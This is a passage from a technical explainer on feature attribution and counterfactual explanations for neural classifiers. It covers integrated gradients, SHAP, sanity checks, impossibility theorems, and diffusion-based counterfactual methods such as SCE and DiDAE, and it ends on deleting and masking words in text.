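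Integrated gradients scales both inputs up together from zero. Their sum reaches 1 when they are at 1 / 1.7, or about 59%, of their full values. Both slopes are 1 until then and 0 afterwards, so each input's attribution is about 59% of its value. The input x₂ gets 0.12 because increasing it raised the output on the first part of the path, although removing it from the actual input would not change the output.

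A classifier's probability also saturates near 100%. The slope of a probability p is p · (1 − p) times the slope of its log-odds, a factor of 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This saturation makes the whole gradient map fainter without changing which pixels rank highest, and calculating the gradient from the log-odds avoids it. Saturation inside the network is more serious because it can affect some features and not others, as it might when a dog's head and body are each enough for the label.

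The gradient can also be steep where removal has no effect. The function 4x(1 − x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at x = 1. Its slope at x = 1 is −4, yet replacing the 1 with 0 leaves the output at 0. Adversarial examples are made using steep slopes like this, by changing many pixels slightly in the directions the gradient gives.

Ancona and colleagues found that integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of a handwritten zero, while occlusion did not. They then replaced pixels in the order each map ranked them. The occlusion ranking changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated-gradients ranking changed it faster. They suggest that replacing a single pixel in the middle has little effect while its neighbours still show the hole, but that replacing many of them together has a larger one.

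### SHAP and interactions between features

SHAP, like integrated gradients, divides the total change in score among the features, but it removes features instead of using gradients. It estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a game's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the fill and restores the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order.

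In the example, x₁ adds 1 if it comes before x₂ and 0.8 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.9. x₂ adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.1. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations to run, so programs run only a sample of them. For photographs, they also hide groups of pixels instead of single ones.

The result of removing a feature depends on how its absence is defined. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a missing feature with a reference value from averaging over the values it usually has, given the remaining features. The two methods agree only when the features are independent. Suppose a model returns x₁ and never uses x₂, but in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and both average zero. Averaging gives each feature half of the credit, because knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, while using a fixed reference value gives x₂ no credit.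 The equal split may describe the data fairly, but it wrongly implies that the model bases its decision partly on x₂.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe all these methods with one tool, the Taylor expansion. It rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms, some of which contain one feature and some of which contain several multiplied together. Terms with several features are interactions. (Many networks have kinks, like the example function, and have no such expansion there. Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the network for these.) They give the example of a classifier that recognises a study room, with each object counted as 1 if it is present and 0 if not:

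f = 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book

With everything present the score is 5. Of this, 3 comes from the book alone and 2 from the three objects together.

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Shapley values | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |

Occlusion assigns the whole interaction to every object involved, so it counts the interaction's value of 2 three times. Shapley values split the interaction equally. Integrated gradients splits it according to the powers of the features, which gives the same result here, but for a term such as x₁²x₂ it assigns two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂. Gradient times input only multiplies each feature's slope by its value, and Grad-CAM does the same with the averaged grids of its layer.

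Gradient times input nevertheless gives 5, 2 and 2, the same as occlusion. The slope for the book, measured with the desk and lamp present, is 3 + 2 · 1 · 1 = 5, so it already includes the interaction. Whether a method appears to count interactions depends on where the expansion starts, even though the occlusion result itself stays the same. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues expanded the function around the actual input, and single-feature occlusion contained no interaction terms. In 2023 they expanded it around the fill, and single-feature occlusion contained every interaction that the feature takes part in.

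Deng and colleagues consider an attribution faithful only if it divides the effect of each interaction exactly once among the features involved. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet this condition, but occlusion does not. Occlusion still correctly measures the effect of removal, since removing the desk lowers the score by 2, from 5 to 3. Treating the desk's Shapley value of 0.67 as the effect of removing it would underestimate that effect by two thirds. When features interact, a rule that divides the total fairly can't also predict the effect of each removal.

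Deng and colleagues also object that covering a patch gives each pixel in it credit for interactions that involve only its neighbours. This matters only when people read an occlusion map pixel by pixel.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods which satisfy the usual conditions, including completeness, tend to produce similar attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients may therefore agree because they share these conditions, whether or not either describes the network well.

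### Tests that randomise the network

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test described earlier (Adebayo et al., 2018). Guided Backpropagation failed it, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Their gradient maps differed clearly from those of normally trained networks, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

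The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The maps stayed similar when they ignored the signs, and a bird was still recognisable after they had randomized several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the bird's outline shows through even when the gradient is meaningless.

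Later papers disputed how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the right object and passed, as the plain gradient did. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that the tests give no reason to prefer one of these two methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original finding. In its image experiments, every method that leaves the gradient unmodified on the backward pass was sensitive to the weights.

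In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make the more basic objection that pure noise passes the tests. The tests often compare maps by structural similarity, which is close to zero when two maps are unrelated, so a program that drew a new random pattern every time would get one of the best possible scores without using the network. Plain gradients in many networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did well.

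Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when the upper layers are randomised. They consider a network g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so a good map will leave it blank both before and after g is randomised. In ResNet-34, where shortcuts carry information past individual layers, randomising the weights of one layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their original values.

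In an occlusion test that replaced image patches with blurred ones, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. One possible reason is that blurring changes an image most where it has edges, and Guided Backpropagation highlights edges, so it could do well in this test without describing how the network works.

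The argument about lower layers applies only while those layers keep their learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, and the Guided Backpropagation maps still didn't change on ordinary photographs. This is good evidence against using the method on such photographs. A method passes the test if its maps change, but this is much weaker evidence in its favour because noise passes too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) nevertheless treats low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the regions its maps highlight are what the model sees.

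### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't guarantee

SHAP and integrated gradients became popular partly because they provably satisfy conditions that sound desirable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of these conditions, completeness and linearity, prevent a method from reliably answering questions about small changes to the input. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

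The main idea of the proof can be shown with a single feature whose value is 1 and whose fill value is 0. Completeness requires its attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), so the attribution gives no information about the shape of f near 1.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Just around 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | rising | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | falling | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | rising | 0 |

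Model B's score rises above 0.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, but is falling by the time the feature reaches 1. A and B have the same attribution, although a small increase in the feature from 1 raises A's score and lowers B's. A and C can give identical scores around 1 and still have different attributions. Linearity extends this to inputs with many features, because a model can depend on just one of them.

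Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Let the specificity be the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the method does worst, and the sensitivity the same for the falling model on which it does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives the correct answer with probability 0.5 in each case, while always answering "rising" is certain to be right in one case and wrong in the other. No complete and linear method can guarantee better results than these guesses. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "responds to this feature" and "does not respond".

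The theorem assumes that the fill lies, at least sometimes, outside the range of small changes being considered, as a black fill normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function farther away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

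The guarantee concerns the worst case among all possible networks. Networks from ordinary training might not be as bad as that worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three datasets of small images. They asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by varying one feature by up to 10% of its range.

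SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is only limited evidence against saliency maps, because the test treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels at a time, while people use maps to find objects and regions. But it does count against the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives perfect answers for small enough changes, and a 10% change in one pixel was apparently too large for these networks.

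Their advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on altered inputs. Suppose that the question is whether the output ever changes by at least ε when one feature varies within a range of width δ. Try n random values and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output. This never gives a false alarm. If the output can't change more than L times as fast as the input, the probability of detecting a real effect is at least

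1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect it 92% of the time. If L is 100, detecting it 90% of the time takes about 575 runs. For most networks, nobody knows L in advance. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray takes about 20,000 runs with L = 1.

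The theorem concerns small changes rather than removal, and it doesn't apply to occlusion or Grad-CAM, which are not complete. In the table above, all three attributions equal the change in output when the fill replaces the feature. With several features, SHAP and integrated gradients still give the correct total for removing everything, but not the effect of removing each feature alone. Running the model on more altered inputs shows how the output responds to those edits, but the inputs may still be out of distribution.

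SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions in the theorem, so it does not show, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that claim, proving that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one trained model to another, and free of ties. If every dog in the training photographs wears a collar, one network may rely on the collar and another on the muzzle. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change between them, so its instability is not a fault.

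### When a gradient map can stand in for removal

A gradient map is the right tool for questions about tiny changes, such as which pixels an adversarial example would exploit. It is also a reasonable shortcut for predicting the effect of removal if the slopes stay nearly constant between the photograph and the fill. To test this for a grey fill over the dog's owner, we can multiply each slope in the region by the difference between the pixel and grey, add up the results, and compare the total with the actual fall in the logit when the network is run with the owner covered. If the predicted fall is 0.2 and the actual fall is 1.5, the map can't replace removal in that photograph. If the predictions are about right for a dozen regions of different sizes, the map is probably an adequate substitute in that photograph for that fill.

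Gradient estimates of a removal's effect are least reliable when the classifier is highly confident or the input contains redundant evidence, because saturation can then give important features small gradients. The estimates also get worse as the removed region grows, because a larger edit moves the input farther from the point where the gradient was computed. Token deletion in a transformer can't be estimated this way, because no input value corresponds to a missing token.

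Gradient maps are more dependable for choosing what to test. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on a more balanced set of photographs rose from 82% to 90%. The map suggested a spurious cue, and the imbalance in the training set and the improvement after retraining supported that interpretation. For a single photograph, covering the face and hair would be a quicker test.

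## Generating an altered image that changes the prediction

Covering the face and hair in a photograph would show whether the doctor-or-nurse network relied on them, but not which of their features mattered. A grey patch hides the hair's length, its colour and the make-up all at once, and any of these could have affected the prediction. An edited photograph can change only the hair colour. Editing can also change properties of the whole image, such as a sepia tone, and add things that were not in the original.

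*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a blond-hair classifier whose prediction changed to "not blond" when an edit darkened the hair, but also when an edit added a beard. Covering parts of a clean-shaven face could never reveal the beard's effect, because there is no beard to cover.

### Decisions that rest on an absence

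Removing parts of an image is least useful when the predicted label means that something is absent. Suppose a network labels a brain scan "no tumour". Covering one part after another will usually leave the label unchanged, and if the network also labels a black image "no tumour", the smallest region that supports the label is empty. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest addition to the scan that changes the network's label to "tumour".

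Their method needs no image generator. It borrows pixel values from scans that the network already labels "tumour":

1. Run the causal search program ReX on each of those scans and store the region that it finds.
2. Take the scan labelled "no tumour" and find the stored scan whose pixels are most similar.
3. List the distinct pixel values in that scan's region.
4. Place a small rectangle on the "no tumour" scan, at the centre of where the other scan's region was.
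5. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and run the network again. Repeat until the label changes or the image has changed too much, then try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the outline of the rectangle that worked.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. They counted an edit as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a limit on how different the image looked. The better version of the method, which used regions that are both sufficient and necessary, succeeded on 85% of the brain scans and, with a looser limit, on 67% of the skin photographs. When they allowed still larger changes, two methods based on image generators changed the label for more of the skin photographs, and so did pasting in the stored region from the most similar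 positive image. But these edits altered the photographs heavily. Pasting replaced the whole lesion in the examples shown, and some of the images from one generator showed a completely different sample. The other generator's images looked much more like one another than the originals did, which suggests it had learned a single change that worked on nearly every image.

Because this method uses no generator, the result can't reflect a generator's biases. But step 3 keeps only the pixel values and discards their arrangement, so the rectangle has the brightness of the tumour evidence without its shape. If that is enough to make the network predict "tumour", that is worrying, but it doesn't show that the network uses brightness to recognise real tumours. A useful control would be to fill the same rectangle with values from scans labelled "no tumour" and see how often the prediction changes anyway.

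### The formula, and why it also produces adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search for a counterfactual as a problem that standard software can solve. Let x be the original input, x′ the altered one, f the classifier score and y′ the score one wants. The program looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the altered input gets the desired score, and the second is small when the alteration is small. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. The search changes the input and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and suggested offering the different results as alternative explanations.

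For tables of personal data, they measured distance as

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far the feature's values typically lie from their median. If the MAD for income is £10,000, raising income by £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance.

Measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences favours explanations that change few features. Suppose a score rises by 2 for each unit of feature A and by 1 for each unit of feature B, and has to increase by 10. The smallest change by this measure is 5 units of A and none of B. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, it is 4 units of A and 2 of B.

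Research on adversarial examples had been solving this problem since 2014, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the solutions coincide. Suppose the classifier is linear near the input, with slopes w, and the score has to change by m. With Euclidean distance, and with parameters chosen so that the score just reaches its target, Wachter and colleagues' method and two standard attacks all make the same change:

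x′ − x = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. In the example it is 5, and the formula gives the 4 units of A and 2 of B.

In an image, that change can be invisible. A linear classifier might have 150,528 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a slope of 0.01 or −0.01. To raise the "cat" logit by 6, the formula shifts every input by 0.004, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Using the sum of absolute differences doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is the same for this edit as for moving 600 of the inputs from one end of the scale to the other. That second edit would look like coloured speckle and be just as uninformative about cats.

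### What separates an explanation from an attack

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject two reasons that Wachter and colleagues gave for why adversarial examples explain so little. The first was that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many features. But other researchers had changed a single pixel, the sparsest possible edit and a quite visible one, and still got answers that made no sense to people. The second was that the images lie slightly outside the space of real images. But adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift think the meaning of the features matters instead. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people know what income is, while a list of pixel values means nothing to them.

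Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that attacks also exist for meaningful features. A loan applicant who gets approved by declaring two more pets than she owns has fooled the system with a feature everyone understands. In his view, an adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly. A classifier that was always right would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that looks most like a given 3. His second, less important criterion is closeness to the original input. A counterfactual that isn't the closest one may include changes that had no effect on the answer, whereas an attack works even if a smaller change would have been enough.

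Misclassification distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't identify which edits are informative. Suppose a network has learned to associate a copyright tag with smiling. If the tag is removed from a picture of a smiling woman, the network classifies her as "not smiling". She is still smiling, so the new classification is wrong and the edited picture meets Freiesleben's condition for an adversarial example. Yet it is also one of the most useful explanations of this network, because it shows that the network relies on the tag.

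Bender and colleagues instead distinguish faithful counterfactuals from adversarial ones by how they change the classifier's score. A network's score has broad trends, such as falling as hair gets darker, and many small local bumps. On their account, a faithful counterfactual follows the broad trends, while an adversarial one exploits a bump. They add that bumps also occur among perfectly realistic images, so keeping an image realistic isn't enough to avoid them. Consistent with this, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that an explanation method and an attack that both search only among a generator's outputs solve the same problem if they use the same generator and may change every feature.

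Freiesleben describes work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) showing that adversarial examples can arise from patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class in the training photographs. On this view, the bumps are not flaws, and an invisible edit may change something that the network uses all the time.

### Editing with a diffusion model

Most recent methods rely on a diffusion model to keep the altered image realistic. Researchers train such a model by mixing photographs with random noise,

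noisy image = √a · photograph + √(1 − a) · noise

and having it predict the noise. The number a runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing else). A trained model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new photograph appears. To edit an existing one, a program adds only a moderate amount of noise, which destroys the fine detail and leaves the main shapes.

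A method called ACE (adversarial counterfactual explanations), as Bender and colleagues describe it, works roughly like this:

1. Make a working copy of the photograph and add a fixed amount of noise to it.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in several steps.
3. Run the classifier on the cleaned image, and trace its gradient back through the denoising steps to the working copy.
4. Change the working copy slightly in the direction that lowers the original class's score, with a penalty for moving away from the original photograph.
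5. Repeat from step 1.
6. At the end, find the areas that hardly changed, put the original pixels back there, and have the diffusion model blend the two parts.

Passing the image through noise filters the gradient. Steps 1 and 2 mostly remove an invisible pattern spread over the pixels, but they preserve a change such as darker hair. The invisible pattern therefore has little effect on the cleaned image, and the gradient contains little of it.

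The amount of noise is a compromise. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026), whose *Counter-DECEIVR* explains networks that detect manipulated faces, criticise ACE for using so little noise that its edits remain close to adversarial ones. A related method, DiME, uses more noise. At those levels a quick estimate of the clean image is too blurry for the classifier, so DiME runs a second denoising process inside every step. Strong noise also makes the generator redraw much of the picture. When Ntrougkas and colleagues increased the strength of their own method, one person's glasses vanished. They attribute this to what the generator had learned about faces, not to anything the detector had responded to.

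### Confining the edit to one region

Even a good edit can be hard to interpret if it changes several things. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier predicted "bulbul", another bird. The edit changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, and any of these could have caused the new prediction.

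Their remedy is to fix a region R in advance and accept only images that get the new label and are identical to the original outside R. If R is the jay's head and the label changes, the changes to the head caused the new label, given the rest of the picture. The head's colour, texture and shape may all have changed at once, though, so the constraint locates the cause without identifying which property was responsible.

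Sobieski and colleagues fill the region using a generator trained to turn an image with a hole directly into a complete one. The surroundings are present from the first step, and at each step the classifier evaluates an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy version. The region can be painted by hand, outlined by a program that finds a named object, or chosen from an attribution map. To choose it from an attribution map, they divide the image into small squares, add up the integrated-gradients values in each, and keep the highest-scoring squares, up to 10%, 20% or 30% of the area.

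On photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, the method changed the classifier's label to the other animal in 95% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the settings, compared with 47% to 88% for the earlier methods tested. Its images also scored as closer to real photographs, though Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge that keeping most of the original pixels helps that score.

Some of their examples suggest that a classifier has several ways to reach the same answer. Adding a tiger's colouring to either the paws or the snout of a cat was enough to change the prediction from "cat" to "tiger". In a photograph of two cucumbers, turning one into a zucchini changed the label for the whole picture.

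But if editing a region changes the prediction, that is only weak evidence that the original decision depended on that region. Sobieski and colleagues also paired photographs with random masks covering 10% to 20% of the image, and edits inside these masks still changed the label in 88% to 97% of cases. They present this as a sign of the method's versatility, but it also means that a generator guided by the classifier can put convincing evidence for a new class almost anywhere, including in places that contributed nothing to the original prediction.

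Another disadvantage of choosing the region from an attribution map is that the edit can't reveal evidence the map misses, because the method can barely change that part of the image. Ntrougkas and colleagues weight their edits by a Grad-CAM map, which made the edits more concentrated. Without the map, all the labels changed, but the edits spread widely.

### The smooth counterfactual explorer

Bender and colleagues wanted explanations that match what the system does (fidelity), that people can understand (understandability), and that contain enough information to act on (sufficiency). They took these requirements from a 1993 work on explaining rule-based computer systems. Their program, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), makes three changes to the diffusion method.

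The first deals with the bumps. Before the search starts, they train a second network to imitate the classifier, using blended pairs of images, adversarially altered images and softened labels, and they build it from smoother mathematical functions. Its score has fewer bumps but should follow the same broad trends. SCE then uses this smoothed copy's gradient to decide where to go, and the original classifier to decide when to stop. One step is

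z ← z − γ · gradient of copy(denoise(z + noise))

where z is the working image and γ the step size. The search ends when the original classifier's score for the old class falls below a threshold, so every success is a real change in the original classifier's answer.

To make its edits easier to understand, SCE restores the original pixels after every step in areas that have changed little. ACE does this only once, at the end, which can undo some of the changes that altered the prediction. SCE also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

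For sufficiency, the program produces more than one counterfactual and doesn't let later ones repeat earlier changes. For example, if a classifier responds to a person's hat, bow tie and background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second has to keep it. Because the program favors small edits, it then removes the hat or changes the background, but not both. It rarely found more than two distinct counterfactuals for an image.

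Bender and colleagues evaluate the results with six measures:

- The flip rate is the share of images for which the method changed the original classifier's answer.
- The non-adversarial rate is the share of those flips that also occur in another copy, trained to imitate the classifier from different starting weights.
- The dominant rate applies when two known features compete. It divides how often the edits mainly change the feature that takes up more of the image by how often that feature really decides the classifier's answer.
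- Sparsity is 1 minus the average change in the other properties divided by the largest change. If an edit changes "smiling" by 4 units and every other property by 1, its sparsity is 75%.
- Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two edits to the same image. Identical edits get 0% and unrelated ones 100%.
- Gain measures whether the edits help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers picks out the flips that changed only a spurious cue, and the classifier trains on those images with their original labels. Gain is the share of its errors that disappear, so going from 70% to 85% accuracy is a gain of 50%.

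FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. Its most striking results came from photographs of faces with an added copyright tag that correlated with smiling. The classifier was a ResNet-18.

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
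| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 72.5% | 30.9% | 69.6% |

DiME's edits changed the predictions of both the classifier and the copy for only 11% of all images, compared with 94% for SCE, even though DiME's flip rate is nearly as high as SCE's.

On ordinary photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, SCE did worse than the other three methods. It flipped 81% of the images, while they flipped 99% or 100%, and all three produced more flips that held in the copy. ACE also had a higher non-adversarial rate than SCE (98.0% against 92.6%). On microscope images of tissue, SCE flipped only 53%, compared with DiME's 93%, though all of SCE's flips held. When a vision transformer replaced the ResNet-18 on the tagged faces, SCE flipped 66.5% of the images, and 63.9% of those flips held. Bender and colleagues say that SCE had the best non-adversarial rate in five of six settings, but their count leaves out ACE's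 100% rate in a setting where it flipped only 3.4% of the images.

They also switched off each part of SCE in turn, using simple pictures of a square on a background. Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped the prediction for 2% of the images instead of 100%. Without the diffusion model, 41% of the flips held in the other copy instead of 96%. Removing the lock cut diversity from 95.5% to 7.4% but lowered the gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%, so varied explanations did little to help repair the classifier on this task.

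The comparison is biased in SCE's favour. SCE follows the gradient of one imitation of the classifier, and a second imitation is used to evaluate the result. SCE therefore searches for changes that imitations respond to, while the other methods search with the original classifier. The gain doesn't depend on the second imitation, so SCE's lead on that measure is better evidence that its edits changed something substantial.

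### Editing what a foundation model represents

SCE is slow, and its locks work by area, so they can't separate features that occupy the same pixels. In October 2026, a group that again included Bender and Müller published a different approach. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start from a foundation model, a large network that others use as a basis for their own classifiers. It turns an image into a list of numbers z. They express z as a combination of directions, each of which ideally corresponds to one property, such as hair colour. To edit property k, they change its amount from c to c′:

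z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

Here v is the direction for that property, and c′ is the lowest or highest amount of it found in a set of real images. A diffusion model then turns z′ back into an image, reusing stored noise from the original so that the pose and layout stay much the same. The method, DiDAE, needs no gradients. On the images of squares, it made about 48 counterfactuals per second, while SCE took close to a minute for each.

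| Dataset | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE | Non-adversarial rate, SCE | Non-adversarial rate, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 90.6% | 77.0% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| Blond hair | 23.4% | 35.5% | 96.5% | 82.7% |
| Tissue images | 22.2% | 35.0% | 78.9% | 61.7% |

For blond hair and tissue, the SCE figures come from a single training run, and DiDAE's gain on the tissue images varied by about 10 points between runs. SCE had the higher non-adversarial rate on all three datasets, but DiDAE's edits were more useful for repairing the classifier on two of them. In a random sample of faces, SCE had often changed the classifier's prediction by adding mask-like shapes and textures that no longer looked like a face. These patterns changed the copy's prediction too, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that the non-adversarial rate can't detect this.

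DiDAE can also search for the properties that a classifier relies on. For a network that tells freight cars from passenger cars, it used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The strongest direction in these photographs represented trains in general and did not help explain the decision. Ranking the directions by how often an edit changed the real classifier's answer put rail tracks and graffiti near the top, just below a direction that changed the body of the car. Training on the track edits raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, averaged over photographs of both kinds of car with and without tracks.

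DiDAE first predicts which edits will work using a simple linear approximation of the classifier, so checking them on the real classifier is essential. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the approximation predicted 309 flips for one direction, but only 4 remained after the researchers generated the images, ran the classifier and confirmed that the intended property had changed. DiDAE also doesn't confine its edits to a region of the image. Its edits for rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so the direction's label may not describe what changed the classifier's answer.

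### Whether a flip has to hold in a copy

The non-adversarial rate is based on the assumption that a change is more faithful if another network also responds to it. Ntrougkas and colleagues, however, consider transfer between their detectors "neither expected nor desired", because each detector relies on its own evidence. The copies that Bender and colleagues use are a fairer test than an unrelated detector, since they are trained to imitate the classifier. But a copy that gives the same answers as the classifier may rely on different evidence.

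In the earlier example, every dog in the training photographs wears a collar. If no cat does, the original network can predict "dog" whenever it detects a collar, and a copy can learn to make the same predictions on every training photograph by using the muzzle. When an edit removes only the collar, the original's prediction changes and the copy's doesn't. The non-adversarial rate is therefore 0%, even though the edit has identified the only feature the original uses.

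A pattern that people can't see can still be part of the basis for a classifier's decision. In a linear classifier, the smallest change that flips the prediction is a multiple of w, the full set of weights that produced the original score. This change describes the classifier exactly, even though it is meaningless to a person. The connection is less certain for a deep network, because the gradients near one image may come from a local irregularity that had little to do with how the network arrived at its score. A change that doesn't work on another network still reflects a property of the first one, but testing it on another network can't show whether that property mattered to the original decision.

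DiME's low rate on the tagged faces is still informative, because other evidence agrees with it. DiME's edits changed many properties slightly and were almost useless for repairing the classifier. If they had mostly removed the tag, the repair should have produced a much larger gain. The flips that failed to transfer in that experiment were probably the kind of accident that the measure is meant to detect.

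When a single edit changes the original network's prediction but not the copy's, it makes more sense to run further tests on the original network. One can undo the edit piece by piece to find the part that changes the prediction, then make the same change in other photographs. One can also compare the scores of unedited photographs that differ in that respect. If the original network gives clearly different scores to photographs with and without collars when the animals are otherwise similar, the collar affects its scores, regardless of how the copy responds. If the edit is a faint pattern, one can measure how strongly the pattern occurs in ordinary photographs. If its strength hardly varies between them, it can't explain why the network classifies them differently, even if adding more of it changes the prediction for every photograph.

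## Removing words and table values

A photograph with a grey patch on it is still a photograph, but removing a word from a sentence can make it ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. Editing a value in a table row can produce a description of a person who couldn't exist, even if each value is ordinary on its own.

### Deleting, masking and rewriting

Suppose a classifier gives the review "This film is never boring" a 92% probability of being positive. To see how much a word mattered, one can delete it, replace it with a mask token (a symbol that stands for a missing word, shown here as a blank) or rewrite that part of the sentence. The scores here are made up.

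| Method | Without "never" | Positive | Without "boring" | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | This film is boring | 4% | This film is never | 45% |
| Mask | This film is ___ boring | 20% | This film is never ___ | 50% |
| Rewrite | This film is often boring | 6% | This film is never funny | 5% |

Deleting "never" reverses the meaning. The drop of 88 percentage points shows that the classifier responds to the negation, but not that it treats "never" as praise, since "This film is never funny" gets only 5%. Deleting "boring" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, which may account for some of the resulting drop. A map made from these drops would mark "boring" as evidence for a positive review, though the word is positive only as part of the phrase "never boring".

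Deleting a word also changes the positions of the words after it. Deleting "never", for example, makes "boring" the fourth word instead of the fifth. This doesn't happen when a vision transformer drops image patches, because the remaining patches keep their positions. An alternative is to leave the word in place and stop the network from using any information from it. Hase, Xie and Bansal note in the supplement to a 2021 paper that this keeps the other words' positions unchanged.

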